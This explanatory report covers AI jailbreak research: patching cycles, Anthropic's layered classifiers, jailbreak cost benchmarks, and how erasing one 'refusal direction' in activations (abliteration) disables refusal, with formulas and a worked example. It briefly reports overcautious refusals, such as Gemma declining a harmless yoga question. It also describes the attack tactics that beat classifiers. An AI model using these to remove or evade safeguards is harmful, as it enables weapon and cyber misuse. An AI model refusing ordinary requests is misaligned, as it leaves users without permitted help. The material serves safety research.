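# The refusal direction, fine-tuning attacks, and whether patched safeguards hold once attackers have the weights

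## What does it mean for safeguards to converge, and why might access to the weights matter?

Developers train chat models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to refuse some requests, including requests for help making weapons or attacking computer networks. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer such a request anyway. Users keep finding new jailbreaks, and developers keep blocking the ones they learn of. Some developers also publish their models for anyone to download, and a person with a copy can alter the model directly, without needing a jailbreak. Progress against jailbreaks may therefore not indicate how well safeguards hold once other people have a copy of the model.

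### How a chat model comes to refuse

A chat model is a program that produces text, and its output depends on its weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as capturing what a model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it.

Developers train a model's weights in stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but does not reliably refuse any kind of request. Post-training then shapes its behaviour with much less computation. Developers train the model on example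 conversations, ask people to rate its outputs, and adjust the weights to make highly rated outputs more likely. For safety, they also train it on harmful questions paired with refusals. Many also use adversarial training, in which they collect known jailbreaks and train the model to refuse them.

Refusal training leaves most of a model's underlying knowledge intact, so a model that declines to explain something can usually still explain it. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, call safety training a "delicate veil" over what the model learned in pre-training.

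Suppose a user types "How do I pick my neighbour's lock?" Software splits the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, here a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically several dozen. Each layer computes an update for every token and adds it to that token's vector. A token's vector x therefore leaves the layer as x + f(x, earlier tokens), where the layer's weights determine the function f. The running vector that collects these updates is called the residual stream, and the vector at a given layer for a given token is called an activation.

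In the first layers, the activation for "lock" holds little information beyond the word. In later layers, the activation at the end of the question can include information from the whole sentence, such as the fact that the lock belongs to someone else. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation at that position into a probability for every possible next token. Safety training has changed the weights so that the opening words of a refusal are likely after this question but unlikely after one about fitting a lock to one's own door. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

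A model's weights stay fixed from one request to the next, while its activations are computed anew each time. Someone who can only type prompts can affect the activations only through the choice of words, but someone with the weights can edit either directly. Researchers have traced much of refusal to a single direction in activation space, which a person with the weights can erase.

### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around the model

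Refusal training is part of the weights, so a copy of the weights includes it. Most commercial services add safeguards that run on the provider's computers and are not part of the weights. An input classifier, usually another AI model, reads each request and blocks those that look dangerous, and an output classifier does the same for the answer. Anthropic lists access controls and offline monitoring alongside its classifiers and safety training. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that also checks customers' identities, suspends and then bans accounts that keep sending suspicious requests, reports the worst cases to the police, and pays for jailbreaks, even buying them on black markets when the price drops to what a novice might spend.

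These outer safeguards have flaws too. Anthropic acknowledges that users can jailbreak the classifiers as well as the model, and it deliberately sets them to block requests that don't look clearly safe, including some that are probably harmless. Still, the first generation of its classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86%, with refusal training alone, to 4.4%. Someone running the same weights at home would have only the refusal training to get past.

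### Four kinds of access

With API-only access, a customer's software sends requests to the provider's service and gets answers back through an application programming interface (API). The customer never sees the weights or activations, and the provider can put every request through its filters.

A fine-tuning API lets customers change a model's weights without direct access to them. The customer uploads a set of examples, the provider trains a version of the model on them, and the customer then uses that version through the provider's service. Huang and colleagues describe the customer as controlling only the data. The provider chooses the training method, can filter the data and keeps the weights.

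Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own machines, leave out the provider's filters and retrain the model as they like. Özcan and colleagues write that releasing a model this way has "no undo button". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts itself, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

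Someone who steals a model's weights has the same technical freedom over the model as its developer. The developer can keep patching its own service, but those patches don't reach the stolen copy.

### The patching cycle

Developers who host their own models patch their safeguards repeatedly. When someone finds a jailbreak, the developer learns of it from monitoring, the internet or a researcher hoping for a reward, then retrains the model or the classifiers to block it. The hypothetical developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues updates its models every 24 hours. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse in 2025, it told readers to expect new jailbreaks and rapid changes in response.

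*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) compares a new jailbreak to a zero-day exploit, the security term for an attack that the defender has never seen. Defenders cannot stay ahead if new attacks take far less effort to develop than new defences, as was the case for language models in early 2025. One way to help defenders is to make each patch protect against more than the attack that prompted it.

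Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a defender could block six known jailbreaking strategies after seeing one successful example of each. A language model wrote many imitations of each example, which the researchers used to retrain an input classifier. The success rate of new attacks using the same strategies then fell by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions of the strategies, which the classifier had not seen, it fell by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

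This is good evidence that one patch can block a whole family of attacks. It doesn't show how much effort it would take to invent a seventh strategy, which determines whether the cycle of attacks and patches is making progress. The method also depends on the developer hosting the model, because the defender has to notice the first successful attack and keep the improved classifier between the attacker and the model.

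### Defining convergence

One can put the question about cost more exactly. Let n count the rounds of patching, and let c(n) be the cost of the cheapest universal attack that still works after round n. If U(n) is the set of all universal attacks that work at that point, and k(a, n) is what it costs to find and use attack a, then

c(n) = the minimum of k(a, n) over all a in U(n),

with c(n) infinite if U(n) is empty.

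Counting only universal attacks excludes lucky one-off successes. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that a user can follow through the many exchanges a harmful project needs. Researchers define universality differently. Clymer and colleagues require a procedure, automatic or trivially easy, that turns any question into an input that the model answers as it would without restrictions. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, counts an attack as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). Fewer attacks meet a stricter definition, so c(n) is at least as high under it, and two measurements are comparable only if they use the same definition.

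Cost can mean money or hours of expert work. Clymer and colleagues plot the time a tester spends evading safeguards against the number of harmful requests the tester gets answered, adding time for each account ban the tester would have received. A figure for c(n) summarizes such a curve in one number. It therefore also reflects the outer safeguards, including those that never block an answer and only slow each attempt.

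If patches only removed attacks, and the remaining attacks stayed as hard as before, c(n) could never fall. It could still stop rising if thousands of attacks took about an hour each, because blocking the easiest would leave another that takes nearly as long. In practice, c(n) can also fall. Once somebody publishes an attack, others can find it with almost no effort. Developers also replace their models, and a new model can be open to attacks that failed on the old one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the example of a capable model that can converse in a language or an encoding that a weaker monitoring model does not understand.

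Safeguards converge in the weak sense if c(n) keeps rising from round to round, and in the strong sense if the rounds end with no universal attack left.

A series of tests would support weak convergence if each round took more effort than the last, with attackers of similar skill and the same definition of success. The institute found that a universal jailbreak took about 10 minutes of expert time on one system and over 7 hours on another released six months later. This suggests weak convergence, but it covers only two systems. Evidence against weak convergence would be a universal attack that took little effort on a heavily patched model, or effort that stayed flat over several rounds. A test that finds an attack gives only an upper bound on c(n), since an easier attack may exist. Even if weak convergence holds, it may not do much good. Raising the cost of an attack from $5 to $50 deters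 almost nobody, and Clymer and colleagues give their novice attacker up to $30,000 to spend.

A single universal attack, however expensive, shows that a system has not yet reached strong convergence. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found one in every system it had tested. Showing that a system has converged is much harder, because an unsuccessful search shows only that one method failed at one budget. In July 2026, FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that it had found no universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at an estimated cost below $14,000. The following month, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* described a universal jailbreak that had got the same model to help with cyberattacks. A mathematical proof could in principle establish convergence, but according to the *International AI Safety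 Report 2026*, such proofs do not yet scale to large models.

### What changes when the attacker has the weights

An attacker with the weights can enter any prompt an API customer can, faces no filters or bans, and can also change the model. The easiest attack on a given model is therefore no harder with the weights than through the API, leaving aside what it takes to get the weights and the computers. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) accordingly treats defending against fine-tuning as strictly harder than defending against jailbreaks.

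A developer cannot patch a copy of the model on somebody else's disk, so an attack that works on that copy once will keep working. The developer can only improve the safeguards in the next model it releases, and even then attackers can keep using the old one. For attackers with the weights, n therefore has to count successive releases rather than rounds of patching, and c(n) becomes the cost of getting the n-th released model to comply by any means, including retraining.

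Strong convergence is unattainable on these terms because, as Casper and colleagues point out, enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so c(n) is finite for every release. They conclude that a developer can at best make the retraining onerous. The remaining question is whether safeguards can converge in the weak sense, with c(n) still rising from one release to the next, when the attacker can change the weights.

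## Do jailbreaks get harder to find as developers patch a model behind an API?

Universal jailbreaks have become harder to find on the best-defended commercial services, at least for requests about biological and chemical weapons. There has been much less progress on other services and for other kinds of request, and attackers have started to automate the search for jailbreaks.

### How long experts need

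Testers at the UK AI Security Institute pose as attackers and record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. Their 10-minute and 7-hour results both concern biological misuse, one of the areas that developers defend most heavily. The expert in the 10-minute test found and applied an already public attack, while the expert in the 7-hour test had to invent a new one. The two attacks performed about equally well.

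The increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours is roughly 40-fold, but two systems are too few to establish a trend. The UK AI Security Institute does not name them, so they may come from developers with different budgets, in which case the comparison would be weak evidence of what patching did to either. It also gives only one time for each system, and another expert might have needed much less or much more. The 10 minutes went mostly on retrieving somebody else's work and the 7 hours on original research, so the two figures don't quite measure the same activity.

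Jailbreaking times differ nearly as much between providers, and between types of harmful request, as they do between older and newer models. Davies, who leads the institute's red team (the group that attacks systems to test them), reports that recent models from different providers took his team from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours to jailbreak. On one model, a jailbreak for biological misuse took about 5 hours, while one for other harmful requests took about 10 minutes. Someone who happened to test a weak provider's model second could have reported that safeguards were getting worse. Davies calls expert time "a pretty rough metric".

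The gap between categories probably reflects where developers have spent their money. A classifier that detects requests about biological weapons doesn't block other harmful ones, and a developer can block a subject more freely if few people have a legitimate reason to ask about it. Even in a well-defended category, the institute found some malicious requests that models answered without any jailbreak.

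Models' resistance to attack was only weakly related to their capability in a public competition, run with the security company Gray Swan, in which people attacked many different models. The institute compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The relationship was slightly positive, with an R² of 0.097, so differences in GPQA scores accounted for just under 10% of the variation in resistance. GPQA is an imperfect measure of capability, as Davies concedes, but a strong link should still have shown up. The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into them.

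OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) fits that conclusion, because the improvement it describes lies mainly in the layers around the model. When OpenAI attacked GPT-5.6 Sol without its outer safeguards, the model resisted jailbreaks about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.5. On a separate test of severe biological requests, the share of safe responses fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. OpenAI nonetheless describes the safeguards around GPT-5.6 as its strongest yet, because it added new classifiers and used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks.

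### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic has published the most detail about such layers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a plain-English list of the kinds of content to allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and to block, such as help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes large numbers of requests and answers of each kind. Software translates and rephrases these examples and recasts some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the same content in unfamiliar forms.

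The researchers use the examples to train an input classifier and an output classifier. They also train the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code between the user and the model, since the output classifier might not detect a coded answer.

The output classifier has the harder job. A harmful answer can begin innocently, and a chat service displays each answer while the model is still writing it, so the classifier cannot wait for the end. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. If y = 1 stands for a harmful answer and t₁, …, tₖ are the tokens so far, the estimate is

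pₖ = P(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ),

and the service cuts the answer off as soon as pₖ passes a fixed threshold. Training penalises the difference between pₖ and the correct label at every position k, which rewards a classifier for recognising trouble early.

A lower threshold stops more jailbreaks but also interrupts more harmless answers. Anthropic's first practical version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Developers patch the system by editing the constitution or adding examples of a new attack, then retraining the classifiers. They don't have to change the chat model.

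### Attacks on successive versions

Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack several versions of these classifiers, and the results are the closest thing to repeated measurements of one developer's defences.

The first test used a prototype to protect the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a platform where companies reward outsiders for finding security flaws, and 183 of them took part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that produced detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

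Nobody got all ten questions answered in even half the detail that the model gives without safeguards. One participant appeared to have done so, but a bug had let the service send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged the answer. When the researchers required about as much detail as an unguarded model provides, the best attack answered six of the ten questions. The prototype resisted attacks partly by refusing so many harmless requests that it was impractical.

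In February 2025, Anthropic opened a classifier-guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public for a week, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. The system held for five days. Over the last two, four entrants got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak and another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

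Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier for attackers than a real attack would be. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer contained enough detail, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have patched them as soon as it noticed an attack. Both points are fair, but 3,700 hours is the total for all participants, including the many who made no progress, and the winning team needed at most seven days.

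Anthropic next offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, protected by an updated version of the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two families of attack that further testing uncovered. Some attackers scattered the pieces of a request through a longer, harmless text. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the question. The researchers responded with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the question.

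The exchange classifier was expensive, so they next put a cheaper classifier in front of it to pick out suspicious exchanges. In the latest version, a linear probe does this first check. The probe uses activations that the chat model computes anyway. If x is a vector of those activations, the probe's score is

s = w · x + b,

where training sets the vector w and the number b. The score is high when the activations point far enough in the direction of w. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer.

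The table shows the results for each version. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of the eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. A universal jailbreak does this for all eight.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty programme | Real traffic refused |
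|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage classifier with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.050% |

The four universal jailbreaks on the oldest version took a self-reported average of 27 hours to find, and the one on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest version and found only one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours.

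These numbers suggest that jailbreaks became harder to find, but the vulnerability counts are small. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards between some of the tests, and the classifiers protected different models. The zero for the two-stage version applies only to the bounty programme. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside it did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

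The last column matters because a developer can always make jailbreaks rarer by refusing more requests. Making jailbreaks harder to find is therefore progress only if harmless requests still get through. Anthropic's newest version has a lower vulnerability rate than the oldest in the table, yet it refuses fewer requests and needs only 3.5% as much computation.

### What a universal jailbreak costs

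The hours experts spend finding jailbreaks are hard to compare, because experts differ and usually attack only a few systems. FAR.AI instead ran the same attacks on models from several companies in June and July 2026 and estimated what an attacker would have to pay.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that one experienced red-teamer chose.

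They tried these attacks on harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they began with 8 requests per domain and dropped any attack that worked on fewer than half. They tested the remaining attacks on 24 new requests and again dropped any that worked on fewer than half. The attacks still left were tested on the full set of 72, where they had to reach the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. An answer counted as a success only if three automated graders found that it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist.

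The price of a universal jailbreak is the average cost of finding one by trying random combinations. On Grok 4.5, from SpaceXAI, 63 of the 1,000 random attacks were universal in at least one domain, so each cost about $58 to find. On Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 were, at about $278 each. The attacks the red-teamer had chosen were universal much more often, with 385 of the 500 universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the price in Grok 4.5's weakest domain, cyber, at $24.

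None of the 1,500 attacks was universal on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers calculated, as a statistical lower bound, that an attacker using this method would probably have to spend at least about $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for these models, if one existed. Many could still exist, because 1,000 random failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, or 300,000 of 100 million combinations.

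Timm and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their prices assume an attacker who already has their software, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The graders missed 23.6% of the successes that human reviewers found, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher. The researchers also didn't check whether the answers were correct, which could matter because a jailbreak can make a model less competent. Cunningham and colleagues found that one attack cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. Timm and colleagues reply that, according to more recent research, this loss disappears as models become more capable.

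Their most important omission is deliberate. They tested only static attacks, which an attacker prepares in advance, and left out dynamic ones, which change in response to the model's replies. Dynamic attacks cost more but tend to work better on well-defended models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found just this difference. Its researchers ran four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Attacks that merely disguised the request almost always failed, while attacks that kept adapting to the model accounted for most of the remaining successes. (The study counted successes on individual requests, so it does not show how many of those attacks were universal.)

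Tests of GPT-5.5 show how much the method matters. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in any domain, which shows that the model resisted low-effort attacks. But a skilled team at the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks with many steps, according to the news site The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version held.

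The leaderboard is better evidence of differences between companies than of progress over time. The security company F5 (2026) also placed Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last among the models it added to its own ranking in August. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic introduced in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Where they tested successive models, the results varied. Expert-chosen attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as its predecessor or more so.

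An attacker who can choose among these services also has no reason to start with the strongest. If several models are capable enough for the job, only the lowest price matters, and in July 2026 that was $58.

### One patching cycle: Claude Fable 5

Anthropic went through a complete round of patching in public in June 2026. On 9 June it released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work, and Fable 5 went to everyone else. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards in the month before the launch, and it had set Fable 5's classifiers more strictly than those of any earlier model.

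According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, its own staff and outside testers, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still expected someone to find one eventually. It said it aimed to make such jailbreaks very expensive, keep other jailbreaks narrow, and catch successful attackers through monitoring. To support that monitoring, it began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days.

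On 12 June, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

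Anthropic considered this a minor bypass. In its tests, less capable models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it reports that researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

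Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The service passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* gives the same dates and traces the restrictions to a cybersecurity jailbreak. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in the model.

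The repair took 18 days, far longer than the 24-hour cycle in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, although Anthropic was also negotiating with the government during that time. Nobody could use the bypass on Fable 5 in the meantime, because Anthropic had switched the model off.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that even before the suspension, several independent organisations had been unable to evaluate Fable 5 fully because it refused some of their test prompts or handed them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic later rewrote the constitution for Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained the classifier to let more legitimate research through. Loosening a classifier this way could reopen a gap, so Anthropic checked that the retrained version still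 generally caught harmful content.

The episode shows that a developer can find out about a bypass, block it and restore the service within weeks, but it shows much less about convergence. The cost c(n) counts only universal attacks, and Amazon's technique was narrow, so the bypass and the patch may both have left c(n) unchanged. The 99% figure applies to one technique, and Anthropic did not estimate how long an expert would need to find another.

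Anthropic has since proposed a five-level severity scale that would help to separate these cases. A jailbreak's level depends on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to obtain. A universal jailbreak would score high on the number of tasks. OpenAI concentrates on blocking universal jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model.

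Other claims about Fable 5 are harder to assess. 0DIN, a company that collects jailbreaks from researchers, says that eleven attacks already in its catalogue worked within hours of the launch, which it considers a low number for a new flagship model. Nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed the count. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic also examined a researcher's unconfirmed claim to have jailbroken the model. Anthropic concluded that some of the examples had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

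### Are the costs really rising?

No provider has shown that patching eventually leaves attackers with no jailbreaks to find. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a February 2026 post by the UK AI Security Institute, reported that the institute had jailbroken every model it had tested. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks in July. But the institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 before its launch, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card. Fable 5 had the best record by mid-July, with no known universal jailbreak after thousands of hours of testing, but its developer still expected one to be found.

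Weak convergence has more support. Experts took much longer to break the second of the institute's two systems. Anthropic's bounty programmes found fewer serious vulnerabilities per attempt in newer classifiers, and the best-defended models now resist the low-effort public attacks that still work on their competitors. Each result has different gaps, so all three are unlikely to be flukes. Timm and colleagues, who have attacked several generations of these systems, also judge the present safeguards to be much more robust than the earlier ones.

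Davies says that every time defenders have made progress, his team has come up with more sophisticated attacks, and that the field is "a long way from cracking it". In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) have since presented what they believe is the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack also beat the input classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5 without starting from a human-written jailbreak.

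Building an automated jailbreaking tool takes skilled researchers, but each new attack then requires mainly computing time and access to the service. If the tool keeps working after a patch, c(n) may barely rise, even though a human expert working by hand would find the patched system much harder to jailbreak. Defenders can use automation too, as OpenAI did before releasing GPT-5.6, and a provider that monitors its traffic may notice an automated search while it is running. No published measurement yet shows which side gains more.

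The best reason to doubt that jailbreaks get harder to find comes from cyber tests of OpenAI's models. The institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards until they blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity. Penligent reports that the institute still found universal jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked each reported attack, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

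The effort appears to have stayed flat over several rounds, which would count against weak convergence. The comparison is imperfect because the testers had practised on GPT-5.5 and were attacking safeguards OpenAI had not finished. But real attackers also learn from one model to the next, and c(n) is meant to include the benefit of that experience.

Progress can also stop if developers stop working on their defences. The results for Grok suggest that a company can release a new model without making the easiest attack any harder. A company with strong defences in biology may also have almost none in other subjects. So far, weak convergence reasonably describes what a few providers have achieved against requests for biological and chemical weapons. The evidence does not support extending it to cyberattacks or to commercial models in general, and Davies reports much less progress where attackers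 can change the weights.

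## What did experiments find about a single refusal direction?

In 2024, researchers found that they could turn off much of a model's refusal by erasing a single direction in its activations, even though refusal training adjusts billions of weights. Adding that direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. Others have since found more directions that affect refusal, and disagree about how many there are. An attacker with the weights mainly needs to know how many directions to erase before the model stops refusing.

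### Finding the direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). The models came from five families: Alibaba's Qwen, 01.AI's Yi, Google's Gemma, and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. The developers had used different kinds of safety training, so refusal might not have worked the same way in every model.

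The researchers gave each model some harmful instructions and some harmless ones, and recorded its activations just before it began to answer. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless).

This method is called difference-in-means. The vector r points from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, and its length is the distance between them. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, a unit vector in the same direction.

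A model yields many such vectors because the averages differ from layer to layer and from token to token. The researchers tested these candidates on a separate set of requests. They discarded any that failed to cause refusal when added or that noticeably changed the model's behaviour on harmless requests when removed. From the rest, they kept the one for each model whose removal reduced refusal most.

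### Erasing the direction and adding it

To erase the direction from an activation x, the researchers replaced it with

x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x).

The dot product r̂·x measures how far x extends along r̂, and the formula subtracts that component from x. This operation is called directional ablation. The researchers applied it throughout the model so that later layers could not reintroduce the direction.

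The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests, and the ablated models refused far fewer. In Llama-3 8B, the share of answers containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%.

For the opposite test, the researchers added the refusal direction, r, to the activations while the models read 100 harmless requests. The models began refusing these too. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

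Together, the two tests support the claim that r plays a causal role in refusal, which neither the averages nor either test alone could support. Harmful and harmless requests also differ in vocabulary and subject, so r might have reflected a difference that plays no part in refusal. If so, erasing r should have left refusal intact. Erasing r might also have stopped refusals only by damaging the model, but damage would not explain why adding r makes the model fluently refuse harmless requests.

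Arditi and colleagues also checked that ablation had not merely blocked the words models use to refuse. They asked an edited Llama-3 8B to repeat the sentence the original model had used to refuse a request, and it did.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" describes the direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal. This reasonably summarizes the two tests, removing the direction and adding it, but doesn't imply that the direction is the only one. If refusal depends on several steps, interrupting any of them could stop it.

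Anyone with the weights can edit them so that the model never writes anything along r̂, which makes the projection permanent. This edit is commonly called abliteration. Arditi and colleagues estimate that it costs less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion weights, and they found little damage to most of the other abilities they tested.

### A worked example

Real activations have thousands of components, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose the average harmful activation is (5, 4) and the average harmless one is (2, 0). Then

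r = (5, 4) − (2, 0) = (3, 4).

The length of r is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

Now take a request with the activation x = (4, 2). Its component along r̂ is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. Ablation therefore gives

x′ = (4, 2) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2).

The new activation has no component along r̂, since 0.6 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 1.2 = 0. The component perpendicular to r̂ hasn't changed, so it keeps any information it held.

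The same operation moves both averages to (1.28, −0.96). They coincide because they differed only along r̂, and ablation removes everything along r̂. Later layers can therefore no longer distinguish the average harmful request from the average harmless one at this point in the model.

But ablation also moves the harmless average, reducing its component along r̂ from 1.2 to zero. Ordinary requests now produce activations that the later layers may rarely have received in training, which could disturb the model's answers.

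Subtracting all of r from every activation would move the harmful average to (2, 0), where the harmless average was, but it would also move the harmless average to (−1, −4). Arditi and colleagues found that subtraction suppressed refusal about as well as ablation did but made the models worse at predicting harmless text.

### Why zero may be the wrong reference point

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that ablation treats zero as if it meant "no refusal", when ordinary harmless activations can lie some way from zero. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and here the constant supplies a better starting point. Writing μ₀ for the harmless average, their corrected operation is

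x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x) + r̂(r̂·μ₀).

It replaces the activation's component along r̂ with the average component for harmless requests. In the example, that average is 1.2, so (4, 2) becomes (2.32, −0.24), and the average harmless activation stays at (2, 0). Adding r afterwards raises the component to 6.2, the average for harmful requests, which should make the model refuse any request.

Marshall and colleagues tested the method on ten models, including Llama 3 70B. In Llama 3 8B, it controlled refusal more consistently than adding a vector, which left the outcome partly dependent on the request. The correction mattered most in a version of RWKV v5, whose architecture differs from those of the 13 models Arditi and colleagues studied. That model produced a jumble of digits and word fragments under plain ablation but answered coherently with the correction.

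This result comes from a single model, and plain ablation evidently works well on many others. The two operations differ by r̂(r̂·μ₀), so they give nearly the same result when the harmless average, μ₀, has only a small component along r̂. The affine account still uses a single direction and changes only which point along it counts as "no refusal". The corrected method still did not give complete control over refusal, and Marshall and colleagues suggest that part of the behaviour may not be linear.

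### How often the edited models complied

Arditi and colleagues compared their edit with jailbreaks on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests with its own classifier for judging the answers. HarmBench runs each model with its default system prompt, the standing instructions that software places before a conversation. The researchers also ran the edited models without one. The table gives the attack success rates.

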